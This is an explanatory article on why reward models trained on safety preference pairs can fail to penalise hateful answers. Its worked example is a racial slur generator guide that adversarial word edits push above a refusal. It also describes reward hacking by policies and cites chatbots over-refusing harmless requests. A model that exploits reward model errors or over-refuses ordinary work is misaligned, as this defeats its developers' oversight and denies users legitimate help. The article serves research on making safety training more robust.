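# Why safety preference data can fail to make reward models penalise racial slur generators and other hateful answers

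## How a reward model learns from pairs of answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training chatbots on judgments about which of several answers is better. Developers use it because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can compare two answers and pick one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect judgments about answers and use them to train a reward model, which scores an answer with a single number. Finally, they train the chatbot to write answers that earn a high score. In reinforcement learning terms, this chatbot is the policy.

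Developers use the same method to teach a chatbot to refuse requests for hateful material. They collect safety preference data, which consists of pairs of answers used to train a reward model to recognise harmful answers. The reward model should then score a refusal above an answer that fulfils the request. Sometimes it does the reverse and rewards the chatbot for fulfilling the request.

Suppose a user asks for a racial slur generator, a program that produces insults aimed at ethnic groups. One answer declines the request (a refusal), and the other supplies the program (a compliant answer). An annotator marks the refusal as chosen and the compliant answer as rejected, and the two marked answers form a preference pair. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) train their reward models on pairs of chosen and rejected answers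 to the same prompt.

### Who marks the pair

The annotator may be a person, usually a paid worker who reads both answers. In an interface from the early work on the Claude chatbots, the worker rated the pair on an eight-step scale that ran from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other, with no midpoint for a tie. Lambert reports that the developers then discarded the strength of the preference and trained the reward model only on which answer the worker preferred. A worker who found the slur generator far worse than the refusal would have contributed the same training example as one who found it slightly worse. Workers also judge under instructions and time pressure, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, and reasonable people may disagree.

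A language model can do the marking instead. In Constitutional AI, the method that made this practice common, developers write a list of principles. A model receives the prompt, a principle and the two answers, labelled A and B, and picks the answer that fits the principle better. Anthropic, which devised the method for Claude, still uses a similar approach. The company reported in January 2026 that Claude uses its constitution, a document on the values it should have, to construct training data that include "rankings of possible responses".

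Much of the appeal of machine labels is their low cost. Lambert puts the price of one human judgment at a dollar or more and that of one machine judgment at less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that machine labels are less noisy than human labels but more biased. Bias is the bigger worry for hateful requests, because a model that applies a principle on hate too narrowly will probably mislabel every similar pair in the same way.

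### From a mark to a score

The reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model. Developers replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and they use the number at the answer's final token (a word or piece of a word) as the score. This is the standard method in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026). The score therefore covers the whole answer and does not show which sentences raised or lowered it.

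The training rule comes from a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each item has a hidden strength, and its chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths added together. If an answer with score r has strength exp(r), the probability that the chosen answer wins is

P = exp(r_chosen) / (exp(r_chosen) + exp(r_rejected)) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen))

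The score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one is the margin, and nothing else enters the formula. Training adjusts the reward model to make the marks in the data as probable as possible, which means making the negative logarithm of P small on average. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, write this loss as

loss = log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen))

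If the reward model gives the refusal 2.0 and the slur generator 0.5, the margin is 1.5, the probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)), or 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. If the label is reversed, so that the slur generator counts as chosen, the same scores give a margin of −1.5, a probability of 0.18 and a loss of 1.70.

The loss also determines how strongly each pair pulls on the scores. The pull on the margin equals 1 − P, which is 0.18 for the correctly labelled pair and 0.82 for the reversed one, about four and a half times as much. A stronger pull is sensible when the model is wrong and the label is right. But the loss contains no term for whether the annotator or the model made the mistake, so when the label is wrong, the mislabelled pair has more influence than the correctly labelled one.

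### Why a pair carries no absolute standard

Adding 10 to both scores in the example gives the refusal 12.0 and the slur generator 10.5. The margin is still 1.5, so the probability and the loss do not change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states the general result that adding a constant to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the comparison probabilities unchanged, even if the constant differs between prompts. The loss therefore allows the reward model to give every answer about slur generators a high score, or every one a low score, as long as the gaps between the scores fit the labels.

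The reward model therefore learns from a pair which answer is worse, but not whether either answer is unacceptable. In another pair for the same request, both answers might be hateful, one mildly and the other severely. The annotator correctly marks the mild one as chosen because it is less bad.

| Preference pair | Chosen score | Rejected score | Margin | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
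| Refusal chosen over slur generator | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| Same scores, label reversed | 0.5 | 2.0 | −1.5 | 0.18 | 1.70 |
| Refusal chosen, 5 taken from both scores | −3.0 | −4.5 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| Mildly hateful answer chosen over severely hateful one | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 |

The first and last rows are identical from the margin onwards. The loss pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down by the same rule, whether a mildly hateful answer was chosen over a severely hateful one or a refusal was chosen over a hateful answer. Lambert makes the same point about preference data in general, noting that the chosen answer is better than the alternative shown but that all the answers shown may be wrong.

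A reward model trains on many thousands of pairs and can combine the comparisons into a single ranking. If some pairs put refusals above mildly hateful answers and others put mildly hateful answers above severe ones, the model can learn the whole order, with refusals at the top. But the data has to include pairs that put refusals above mildly hateful answers, or the model has to extrapolate from something similar. Even a complete ranking has no cutoff between acceptable and unacceptable answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that a company that wanted to block every answer below a certain score would first have to calibrate the scores by some other means.

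Recording the strength of preferences helps only partly, because adding the same constant to both answers' scores still leaves the loss unchanged. Lambert writes that Meta used preference strength for its Llama 2 chatbots by subtracting a required gap from the margin inside the loss, based on how far apart the two answers' ratings were. With a required gap of 1, the loss on the refusal and the slur generator rises from 0.20 to 0.47, and training pushes their scores further apart.

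### From the score to the chatbot

Once the reward model is ready, the preference pairs have done their work and training moves to the policy. The policy receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the chatbot as it stood before this stage, which they call the reference model. The policy thus maximises

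average score − β × (distance from the reference model)

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Lambert derives the best possible policy under this objective. It takes the probability that the reference model gave to each answer, multiplies it by exp(score / β), and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

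If the reference model answers the slur-generator request with only the two answers from the example, each half of the time, and β is 0.5, the margin of 1.5 multiplies the odds of a refusal by exp(3), or about 20. The trained chatbot then refuses 95 per cent of the time. If the two scores were swapped, it would refuse 5 per cent of the time. If the two answers are the mildly hateful and the severely hateful one, the chatbot learns to give the mildly hateful answer 95 per cent of the time. A constant added to both scores cancels here too, so this stage does not supply the missing standard.

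A real policy can write any answer, so errors in the reward model do more harm than the toy case suggests. Optimisation pushes the policy towards whatever scores highly, including answers that score highly by mistake. Exploiting the reward model's errors in this way is called reward hacking. Lambert describes an early experiment in which researchers split a preference dataset in half and trained one reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and used the other as a check. Both scores improved up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, further gains on the reward model used for training no longer carried over to the other.

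Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the same preference pairs without a separate reward model. It replaces each answer's score in the Bradley–Terry loss with β times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. Like a reward model, the policy therefore learns from each pair only which answer is worse.

### Three ways the lesson can go wrong

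*The needed pairs are missing.* A reward model may never see a refusal paired with the kind of hateful answer that the policy later produces, or may see it so rarely that an error barely changes the average loss. Suppose that in a set of a thousand pairs, only one contains a certain kind of hateful answer, and the model scores that answer above the refusal. The loss is about 1.70 on that pair and about 0.20 on each of the others. The error raises the average loss from 0.201 to 0.203, which nobody watching the training would notice.

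In a paper for the 2025 machine-learning conference ICML, Lukas Fluri and five co-authors proved a theorem that formalises this worry. If a badly behaved policy gives answers that are rare enough in the training data, there is a reward model with a low average error for which that policy is the best one. Their example is a chatbot whose developers did penalise harmful answers. Such answers come in so many forms that at least one will be rare in the data, and the policy can end up using it. The theorem shows that such a reward model is possible but not how often training finds one, and Fluri and his co-authors expect neural networks to do better in practice than this worst case.

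*The label records something other than "this is unacceptable".* This happens when an annotator chooses between two hateful answers, though the annotator has done nothing wrong. In other cases the annotator responds to overall quality, and safety is only part of that. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in medicine in *Preferred, Not Safer*, where clinicians both picked the better of two chatbot answers and rated each answer for harmlessness. In 46.0 per cent of 5,162 comparisons, the chosen answer was rated no higher on harmlessness than the rejected one. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted the choices slightly better than harmlessness and accuracy did.

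Most of the 46.0 per cent are ties, since the chosen answer was strictly less safe in only 4.0 per cent of comparisons, and a tie between two harmless answers is not a failure. Clarity and completeness also matter in medical advice. Hateful requests may well differ, because the two answers in a pair often differ much more in how harmful they are. But there too, a sincere preference label from an expert can contain little information about safety.

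A good fit to the labels will not expose the problem either. Suppose that annotators would score the refusal 1.0 above the compliant answer if they read attentively. When hurried, however, they favour answers in a familiar format, which adds 1.5 to the compliant answer's score. Their labels will then mostly favour the compliant answer, as though the refusal's margin were −0.5. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that Bradley–Terry scores can represent such a consistent habit perfectly. The reward model would predict the labels well and still score the compliant answer above the refusal.

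*The label is right, but the model learns to predict it from a surface feature.* A surface feature is a property of the wording, such as length, dialect or an opening apology, that does not itself make an answer harmful or harmless. A refusal and a slur generator differ in dozens of ways, and the label doesn't show which difference determined the preference. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as a basic weakness of Bradley–Terry training, because the model has to infer the reason from patterns across many similar pairs, and misleading patterns produce misleading scores.

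A reward model can fit its training pairs equally well whether it mainly rewards harmless answers or short ones. Suppose an answer's score is *a* points for being harmless plus *b* points for being short, and every refusal in the training data is short while every compliant answer is long. The margin on each training pair is then *a* + *b*. A model with *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0 rewards only harmlessness, while a model with *a* = 0.25 and *b* = 1.25 mostly rewards shortness, yet both have a margin of 1.5 and a loss of 0.20 on every pair. They differ on a new pair in which the refusal is three paragraphs long and the hateful answer is one line long. The margin there is *a* − *b*, which is 1.5 for the first model and −1.0 for the second, so the second model scores the hateful answer higher.

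Surface features can also mislead in the opposite direction, causing over-refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Lambert recalls chatbots in 2023 that declined to explain how to "kill" a process on a Linux computer. He warns against blaming the training method alone, since the instructions that companies gave those chatbots also played a part. More pairs of the same kind would not have distinguished the two models in the calculation, because only pairs in which the usual link between harm and length does not hold could do so.

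## The racial slur generator example: a correct ranking that small edits reverse

Tamber and colleagues tested a real reward model on a counterpart to the slur-generator request. Their paper's appendix includes the request, two answers and several altered versions. The user asks for a step-by-step guide. The chosen answer refuses, calls the project unethical and offers to explain how to combat racism instead. The rejected answer is an eight-step guide of about 400 words that starts by defining a slur and ends with advice on sharing the finished program. It contains no slurs or code, but it complies with the request.

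The reward model was built from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a Meta language model with about 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It correctly scored the refusal above the guide. The researchers then altered the guide in three ways, changing only the text from step 6 onwards, and each altered version outscored the refusal.

One version took 4,295 crude edits to characters and words. Another took 371 word replacements by HotFlip, a method from earlier research on text classifiers. The last took 195 replacements by a method that favours words that fit their surroundings, called in-context replacement here. Each edit is small, but together they in effect rewrite the ending of the guide. Steps 6 to 8 contain only about 150 words, so the crude edits come to nearly 30 per word, and even the 195 replacements come to more than one per word.

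The edits change the steps on testing, refining and sharing the program. They leave the beginning of the guide intact, including step 5, on writing the program, so all three versions still give the user most of what they wanted. Tamber and colleagues report only the order of the two answers, so we can't tell how close the scores were.

In a separate test, they left the guide unchanged and added an irrelevant line to the start of the refusal, in which the chatbot appears to obey an intruder's instruction. The refusal's score went up. The ranking stayed correct and the margin widened, but the increase is still an error. A policy trained on such scores would gain by adding irrelevant text to its refusals. The error seems uncommon. In a larger test, inserted sentences raised the score of a chosen answer only 2.33 per cent of the time.

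### What the score may be following

This reward model ranked the plain guide below the refusal, so it had learned something that distinguished the two. But what it had learned depended heavily on the wording of the last three steps.

Two of the altered endings are mostly gibberish. People and chatbots rarely write half a guide in good English and the other half in scrambled fragments, so the training data probably contained almost no pairs from which a model could learn to score such an answer. The reward model had to extrapolate and did so badly, which looks like the problem of missing pairs.

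The version with in-context replacements is ungrammatical but legible, and it suggests a different explanation. Parts of its ending are now warnings that the material is dangerous to share and that racist content is not allowed. Such phrases are typical of refusals. A reward model that had learned to reward the phrases themselves would give a guide a higher score for containing them.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this explanation. First, the original guide already had disclaimers (step 7 told the reader to make sure the program did not promote hate, and step 8 described it as educational), yet it still scored below the refusal. Second, the altered ending also includes advice to make the program almost useless, so a small part of the rise in score may be deserved, though not enough to put the guide above a refusal. Separating these effects would require scoring the disclaimers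 apart from the other changes, which Tamber and colleagues did not do.

### Where the pair came from

Tamber and colleagues do not state where they found the request and its two answers, whether the pair was in the reward model's training data, or what the limit on edits was for this example. Their main experiment stopped after 512 steps, but the crude edits took 4,295, so at least those must come from a longer run. The caption names only the underlying language model, so the scorer could be the ordinary reward model or one of the versions that the researchers had hardened against such edits.

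One of the two sources of training data was a collection described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), whose prompts come from WildChat and ShareGPT, two large sets of real conversations with chatbots. *HelpSteer3-Preference* sampled the WildChat prompts by topic and complexity, and the ShareGPT prompts by language. These prompts could have included a request for a slur generator, but the sampling did not ensure it.

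The other source is more informative because its creators selected safety pairs deliberately. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) drew these pairs from WildGuardMix, a dataset of harmful and harmless requests with both refusals and compliant answers. They marked the refusal as chosen for harmful requests and the compliant answer as chosen for harmless ones, which should discourage over-refusal. These safety pairs make up 6,709 of the roughly 77,000 pairs in the version of the collection that Tamber and colleagues used.

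Liu and colleagues filtered the safety pairs twice. An early reward model, trained only on their other data, already ranked the right answer higher in most pairs with plain requests. They therefore dropped those pairs and kept the adversarial ones, whose requests try to get around a chatbot's safety training. But adding all the adversarial pairs harmed the reward model's general performance more than it improved its safety, so they kept only those that the previous reward model had already ranked correctly.

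A bare request for a slur generator is the kind of plain request that the first filter removed. So if the published pair came from WildGuardMix, it was probably not in this part of the training data. That would not be surprising, since the early reward model handled most plain requests without such training.

The second filter matters more. It removed every adversarial pair in which the reward model scored the answers in the wrong order, including any in which a compliant answer to a harmful request scored higher than the refusal. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, these pairs have the strongest effect on the scores. Removing them was reasonable because some may have had wrong labels, and keeping them all measurably worsened results elsewhere. Liu and colleagues also report that the filtered set improved safety scores with almost no loss in general performance. But the resulting data contains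 few examples of the harmful answers that a reward model is most likely to overrate.

### The same test on a hundred prompts

A single example chosen for an appendix cannot show how common the problem is. For their main experiment, presented at ICML in 2026, Tamber and colleagues used prompts from RewardBench 2, a public test that sets one better answer against three worse ones. They discarded every prompt on which any tested reward model already made a mistake, sampled 100 of the rest, and edited all three worse answers to each. An attempt succeeded if the edited answer outscored the better one within 512 steps.

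| Kind of edit | Edits in the slur-generator example | Success against base model | Average edits, base model | Success against hardened model | Average edits, hardened model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude edits | 4,295 | 93.3% | 98 | 62.7% | 276 |
| HotFlip replacements | 371 | 95.3% | 94 | 64.7% | 272 |
| In-context replacements | 195 | 99.3% | 49 | 97.0% | 83 |

The averages count every failed attempt as 512 edits. Against the base model, in-context replacements reversed the ranking for 298 of the 300 rejected answers. Only HotFlip needs access to the reward model's internals, and the other two methods succeeded about as often.

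The slur-generator guide was much harder to make score above its refusal than the average rejected answer. It took about four times as many word replacements of either kind and 44 times as many crude edits. The reward model may have penalised this guide more firmly than most bad answers. But the edits were also confined to the last three steps, and the reward model may have been a hardened one. Either of these would raise the number of edits needed.

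The percentages may not hold for hateful requests, because RewardBench 2 covers factual accuracy, mathematics and instruction-following as well as safety, and Tamber and colleagues do not report safety results separately. They also count successes by score alone, so some edits that added dozens of words may have succeeded by improving the answer. They acknowledge that many single in-context replacements that raise a score may be valid. This is less of a concern for a guide that keeps its first five steps.

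### Training on altered answers

The hardened model in the table is the product of adversarial training, which means training a model on inputs designed to make it fail. For each answer in a training batch, chosen or rejected, Tamber and colleagues made an altered copy. They then added a penalty to the usual loss whenever the copy scored higher than the original:

penalty = w × max(0, r_altered − r_original)²

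Here w sets the strength of the penalty. If the original guide scores 0.5 and the altered copy scores 1.2, the penalty is 0.49 × w. If the copy scores 0.3, there is no penalty. The formula needs no definition of harm or new labels, so it is easy to apply to any kind of answer.

For the same reason, the penalty can only protect a ranking that is already right. If the refusal outscores the guide and no altered copy can outscore the guide, then the refusal also outscores every altered copy. But if the reward model already scores the guide above the refusal, the penalty does nothing to correct that.

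The combined method in the table trained on crude edits, HotFlip replacements, inserted sentences, and small shifts in the numbers that represent each word inside the model. It reduced the success rates of crude edits and HotFlip by about 30 percentage points each, and that of inserted sentences from 2.33 to 0.03 per cent. In-context replacements, which were not part of the training, needed more edits but still succeeded 97.0 per cent of the time, so the protection carried over to them only partly. This is discouraging for the slur-generator case, where in-context replacements needed the fewest edits and produced the most readable text.

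A reward model trained more strongly, on HotFlip alone, did better, bringing the three success rates down to 30.3, 42.0 and 89.7 per cent. Ordinary accuracy hardly changed with either method. Averaged over two public tests, it was 63.3 per cent for the base model, 62.9 for the combined method and 62.8 for the strong HotFlip training. Both methods therefore improved robustness with little loss of accuracy, but many attacks still succeeded.

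The figures also depend on how extensively the attacker searches for successful edits, so a developer who runs only a modest search could think the problem nearly solved when it isn't. Tamber and colleagues showed this with a related model that retrieves documents for a search engine. With a modest search, adversarial training appeared to cut the attack's success rate from 72 to 9 per cent. With a larger search, the attack succeeded against the same two models 99.7 per cent of the time without the training and 78.0 per cent with it.

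Tamber and colleagues tested three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models trained on 26 million preference pairs and, as far as they know, without adversarial training. The models did not become steadily harder to fool as they got larger. Crude edits succeeded against 86.0 per cent of answers for the 1-billion-parameter model, 57.3 per cent for the 3-billion model and 84.0 per cent for the 8-billion model. The 3-billion model was also the most robust to both kinds of word replacement, and inserted sentences worked best on the 8-billion model. With only one model at each size, it's hard to know how much of this is chance.

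The amount of data may matter more. The 3-billion-parameter Skywork model and the base model in the table started from the same Llama model, yet crude edits succeeded 57.3 per cent of the time against the Skywork model and 93.3 per cent against the base model. This comparison is only suggestive because the two models differ in more than the number of training pairs. Howe et al., in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, studied language models other than reward models. They found that extra computing power helped attackers more than it helped adversarial training, although making adversarially trained models larger might give defenders the advantage in the long run.

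### Whether a policy would ever write such text

All of these edits came from a program designed to fool the reward model. A chatbot in training, by contrast, is penalised for drifting from the reference model, which keeps its output close to ordinary text. It may therefore never write anything like the altered guides, in which case their scores would do no harm.

A rough calculation with the formula for the best possible policy shows that this objection holds for guides scrambled into gibberish. Tamber and colleagues trained policies with β, the strength of the drift penalty, at 0.01 and 0.02. If an altered guide scores 1 point above the refusal and β is 0.02, its probability relative to the refusal is multiplied by exp(50), or about 5 × 10²¹. But if the reference model gives each of 150 scrambled words a chance of one in ten thousand, the passage starts with a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰⁰, and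 the policy would almost never produce it even with the extra factor.

But if the reference model would write a certain fluent but hateful answer once in a million attempts, the same factor is more than enough to make it the best possible policy's usual answer. Real training falls well short of that policy. In these experiments, the trained policy wrote four answers to each prompt, so it would seldom produce a one-in-a-million answer by chance. It could still reach that answer gradually if smaller changes along the way also raised the score.

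Tamber and colleagues reply similarly to the objection, arguing that the policy itself is an adversary that adapts to the reward model and searches for its errors. To test this, they trained Llama policies against the base reward model and against hardened ones. Those trained against hardened models drifted less from the reference model.

They also did slightly better when another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged their answers. For the 8-billion-parameter policies with β at 0.02, it rated the answer from the policy trained with the moderately hardened reward model better in 46.1 per cent of comparisons and the answer from the policy trained with the base reward model better in 39.9 per cent. The rest were ties. With β at 0.01 the gap was smaller, 46.3 per cent to 42.6 per cent.

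The moderately hardened 8-billion-parameter reward model was also a little more accurate on ordinary pairs than the base model, which could explain some of the gain. But a more strongly hardened version had almost the same accuracy as the base model, and its policies won by similar amounts, so robustness itself seems to have helped.

Whether it helped with hateful requests is unknown. The 1,774 test prompts came from WildBench and Arena-Hard, two collections of general tasks, and the judge had to weigh safety alongside other qualities. Nobody counted how often the policies refused requests like the one for a slur generator. Tamber and colleagues also don't show a policy that arrived at a hateful answer by exploiting the kind of error in their example. Their results support the general claim that policies exploit fragile reward models, and make it plausible that a policy could arrive at hateful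 answers this way.

### REFORM: repairing answers that the reward model gets wrong

The penalty in adversarial training works on generic alterations. REFORM, the method Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) present in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, instead looks for answers that a particular reward model scores wrongly and turns them into new preference pairs.

A failure is useful when an answer is clearly good or clearly bad and the reward model scores it the wrong way. A refusal of a harmful request, for example, is clearly good. To find such failures, a chatbot that has already learned the preferences writes new versions of a chosen answer, and the reward model's scores guide it towards versions that the reward model scores too low. In the paper's illustration, a refusal to explain bomb-making gets a low score when some of its words are in capitals. A corresponding search looks for harmful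 answers that score too high.

Pathmanathan and Huang do this for only 5 per cent of the training pairs, or about 2,100 pairs in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data and 3,750 in BeaverTails, another public collection of safety preference data. They pick the pairs with the lowest loss, citing earlier evidence that such pairs have a large influence on what a reward model learns. Further training on these pairs would change the scores little, but training on a new version that reverses the ranking changes them a lot. The researchers keep only the versions that reverse the ranking, label them correctly, add them to the original data and train a new reward model from scratch.

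Liu and colleagues did nearly the opposite with their adversarial pairs, keeping only those that the reward model already ranked correctly. The two results need not conflict, because Liu and colleagues filtered existing pairs, some of which may have been mislabelled or unusual in other ways, whereas REFORM makes small changes to pairs that the reward model ranks with confidence.

To test the repaired reward models, Pathmanathan and Huang changed the surface wording of test answers in four ways, such as adding length, and measured how much the share of correct rankings fell. A workshop version of the paper, *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, extended the tests from Mistral 7B to the larger Qwen 2.5 14B, where it reports an average improvement in robustness of 35 to 45 per cent. Accuracy on unaltered pairs held up, and so did the quality of answers from chatbots that used the repaired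 models' scores.

The method was better than simpler methods at finding good answers that scored too low, but only about as good at finding bad answers that scored too high, which is the error in the slur-generator example. Pathmanathan and Huang also labelled the new pairs automatically, using a Gemini model to check whether the altered answers still belonged on the right side of each pair. They suggest that another round of human judgments could improve the data.

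REFORM also keeps the labels of the original pairs. It pairs a new version of the rejected answer with the original chosen answer and trains the reward model to prefer the chosen one. This is correct when the chosen answer is a refusal, but when both answers are hateful and the chosen one is merely milder, the repaired reward model prefers the milder hateful answer more reliably.

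## Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data: choosing the less harmful of two answers

Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless set, one of the most widely used collections of safety preference data, contains many pairs in which both answers are harmful. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe how they built it in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, talked with Anthropic's chatbots and compared two answers at each turn. For the helpful half of the data, they asked for ordinary assistance and marked the more helpful answer. For the harmless half, they red-teamed the chatbots, which means they deliberately tried to draw out harmful answers, and marked the more harmful answer. That answer was labelled rejected and the other chosen.

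Anthropic gave the workers no definition of harm. It suggested kinds of attack, such as asking for help with a robbery or provoking toxic language, but otherwise relied on the workers' intuitions. Bai and colleagues hoped that a large, varied set of judgments would be as useful as a smaller, closely checked one. They chose their regular workers for writing quality rather than for how well the workers' labels agreed with other people's. They also left out comparisons in which the worker reported only the weakest preference.

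The harmlessness data has about 44,000 comparisons, a little over a quarter of the total, and the helpfulness data has about 118,000.

### How a hateful answer becomes the chosen one

If a worker asks for a slur generator and the chatbot offers two working programs, the worker correctly marks the more elaborate one as more harmful. The cruder program becomes the chosen answer, and the pair doesn't record that both are unacceptable.

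Such pairs became more likely as a conversation went on, because it continued from the answer that the worker had marked as more harmful. By the second or third turn, the chatbot was often replying to a history in which it had already complied. Bai and colleagues chose this design so that workers could fully explore the chatbot's weaknesses. In early trials, workers got confused and made errors when they had to provoke harmful answers but also pick the less harmful one. However, Bai and colleagues concluded that the data "only tells models what *not* to do". Beyond the first turn, it rarely included a thoughtful reply to a harmful request, such as one that explains the problem and tries to talk the user out of it.

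Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) measured the result in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, an audit of the dataset. They read 400 conversations to develop categories, then sorted a random tenth of the 42,000 chosen answers in the main harmless set. They looked only at how each chosen answer dealt with the request, and did not question the workers' ideas of harm.

Only 11.8 per cent of the chosen answers were acceptable, meaning they refused for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5 per cent were harmless only because the chatbot had failed, for example by producing nonsense, repeating the question or misunderstanding it. The remaining 43.7 per cent were harmful. They carried out the request or expressed harmful opinions about minorities, and were chosen because the alternative was worse. If the sample is representative, about 5,000 of the 42,000 chosen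 answers respond well to a harmful request, and about 18,400 are harmful.

When one answer is confused and the other is hateful, annotators are right to prefer the confused one. But a reward model trained on many such pairs can learn to reward confused answers as much as clear refusals.

The researchers sorted the answers themselves and looked at each one once, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have disagreed. They give no separate figure for hateful requests. When they grouped the workers' requests by topic, racist language and offensive language were two of the ten groups, and others included theft, drugs and privacy. One group had no harmful purpose, and another worker tried to red-team the chatbot by asking what it would write in alphabet soup. The dataset gives such a request the same weight as one about violent crime.

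### The cleaned version and its table

A second study reached a similar figure with a different method. For *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair four times, ignoring the original labels. They removed a pair as toxic if GPT-4 judged both answers toxic or harmful. (The paper's main text mentions only the chosen answer, but the instructions to GPT-4 required both.) They also removed pairs with an empty answer, pairs with identical answers, and pairs whose answers were so similar that GPT-4's four verdicts split evenly. The remaining pairs form CHH-RLHF, a cleaned version of the data.

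| Set | Pairs | Toxic | Empty | Repetitive | Too alike | Kept, GPT-4 agrees with label | Kept, GPT-4 prefers rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 76,256 | 634 | 54 | 548 | 2,368 | 51,714 | 20,938 |
| Harmless test | 2,307 | 903 | 4 | 0 | 116 | 799 | 485 |
| Helpful test (base) | 2,341 | 18 | 4 | 2 | 72 | 1,706 | 539 |

In the harmless test set, 39.1 per cent of the pairs were toxic, close to the 43.7 per cent of chosen answers that were harmful in the hand-sorted sample. This is a better guide than the training set's figure of 0.8 per cent, which covers fewer than half of the 160,800 pairs in the public training data. The pairs it covers are probably almost all from helpful conversations, since about a tenth would have been toxic if harmless conversations had been included in proportion.

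GPT-4 also preferred the originally rejected answer in 485 of the 1,284 remaining harmless test pairs, or 37.8 per cent. Not all of these labels are wrong, because the workers had judged harm alone, whereas GPT-4 was told to value helpfulness and harmlessness equally. It could therefore prefer an answer that was slightly more harmful but much more useful.

Cleaning seems to help. When Liu, Yi and colleagues trained two chatbots with DPO, the versions trained on the cleaned data scored 0.8 points higher on the harmless test set than those trained on the original. But the scores came from another reward model, which may itself misjudge some answers. And because cleaning only removes pairs, it does not add a better answer, such as a refusal, where both answers were hateful.

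Pairs with the most useful contrast, a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one, are scarce. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to look for them among 49,388 pairs from single-turn conversations. It rated 87.2 per cent of the rejected answers safe, so at most 12.8 per cent of the pairs could have that contrast. However, the sample is larger than the whole harmless half, so it must include helpful conversations, where one would expect both answers to be safe.

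### Labels that look wrong

A hateful answer can be correctly labelled as chosen if the other answer is more harmful, but other labels in the data appear to be mistakes. To look for these, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, 2024) trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different random orders. For each pair, they averaged the ten margins (the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's). The average was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, even though the models had been trained on those labels.

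To check whether the models or the labels were wrong, the researchers had GPT-4 label a separate validation set. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 16.4 per cent of the 500 pairs with the lowest average margins, 54.4 per cent of those with margins near zero, and 95.6 per cent of the 500 with the highest. The researchers also ordered the data by margin and trained new reward models on separate tenths of it. Models trained on either of the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing, and those trained on either of the next two did about as well as guessing. Reversing the labels in the two lowest tenths made that data useful for training.

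Training on the clearest pairs caused a different problem. In one such pair, the user asked for a singer's home address, and a blunt refusal beat a compliant answer by an average margin of 9.16. When a reward model was trained only on the tenth of the data with the largest margins, its training loss soon fell almost to zero, but it did not perform best on new pairs. Wang and colleagues conclude that it had learned superficial patterns.

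Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) report a newer audit with a stronger judge in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro examine training pairs next to similar pairs with conflicting labels, and it found fault with 14.9 per cent of 1,490 randomly chosen pairs. The errors in the wider audit included cases in which a worker had preferred harmful instructions to a safe refusal, the kind of mistake that would teach a reward model to favour a slur generator. Language models are not a reliable standard either. Three of them agreed unanimously on only 48 per cent of the suspicious pairs they judged from the test set.

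Song and colleagues also tracked how a chatbot learned from the faulty pairs during DPO. Late in training, its ranking of the answers matched the label in 71 per cent of clean pairs but only 41 per cent of faulty ones. A mislabelled pair affects the scores more than a correctly labelled one, but correct labels on similar pairs can outweigh it, unless most of those pairs have the same error. Methods that reverse a label when several reward models score the answers the other way have the same weakness, since those models were trained on labels from the same workers.

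### How disagreement shrinks the margin

In a sample of about 320 comparisons from both halves of the data, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63 per cent of the time. Some of the disagreement will come from carelessness. Some, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns, will come from unresolved differences over values, such as whether a joke is racist or merely tasteless, and the Bradley–Terry loss does not distinguish these from careless errors.

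Suppose a share q of annotators prefers the compliant answer to the refusal, and the rest prefer the refusal. If the reward model gives the refusal a margin of m, the average loss is

(1 − q) × log(1 + exp(−m)) + q × log(1 + exp(m))

The first term falls as m rises and the second grows. With P as the predicted probability that the refusal wins, the two pulls are (1 − q)(1 − P) and qP. They balance when P = 1 − q, so the reward model fits best when its prediction matches the share of annotators who preferred the refusal. Solving for the margin gives

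m = ln((1 − q) / q)

The last column below applies this margin to the simple chatbot used earlier, which starts out refusing half the time and has β = 0.5.

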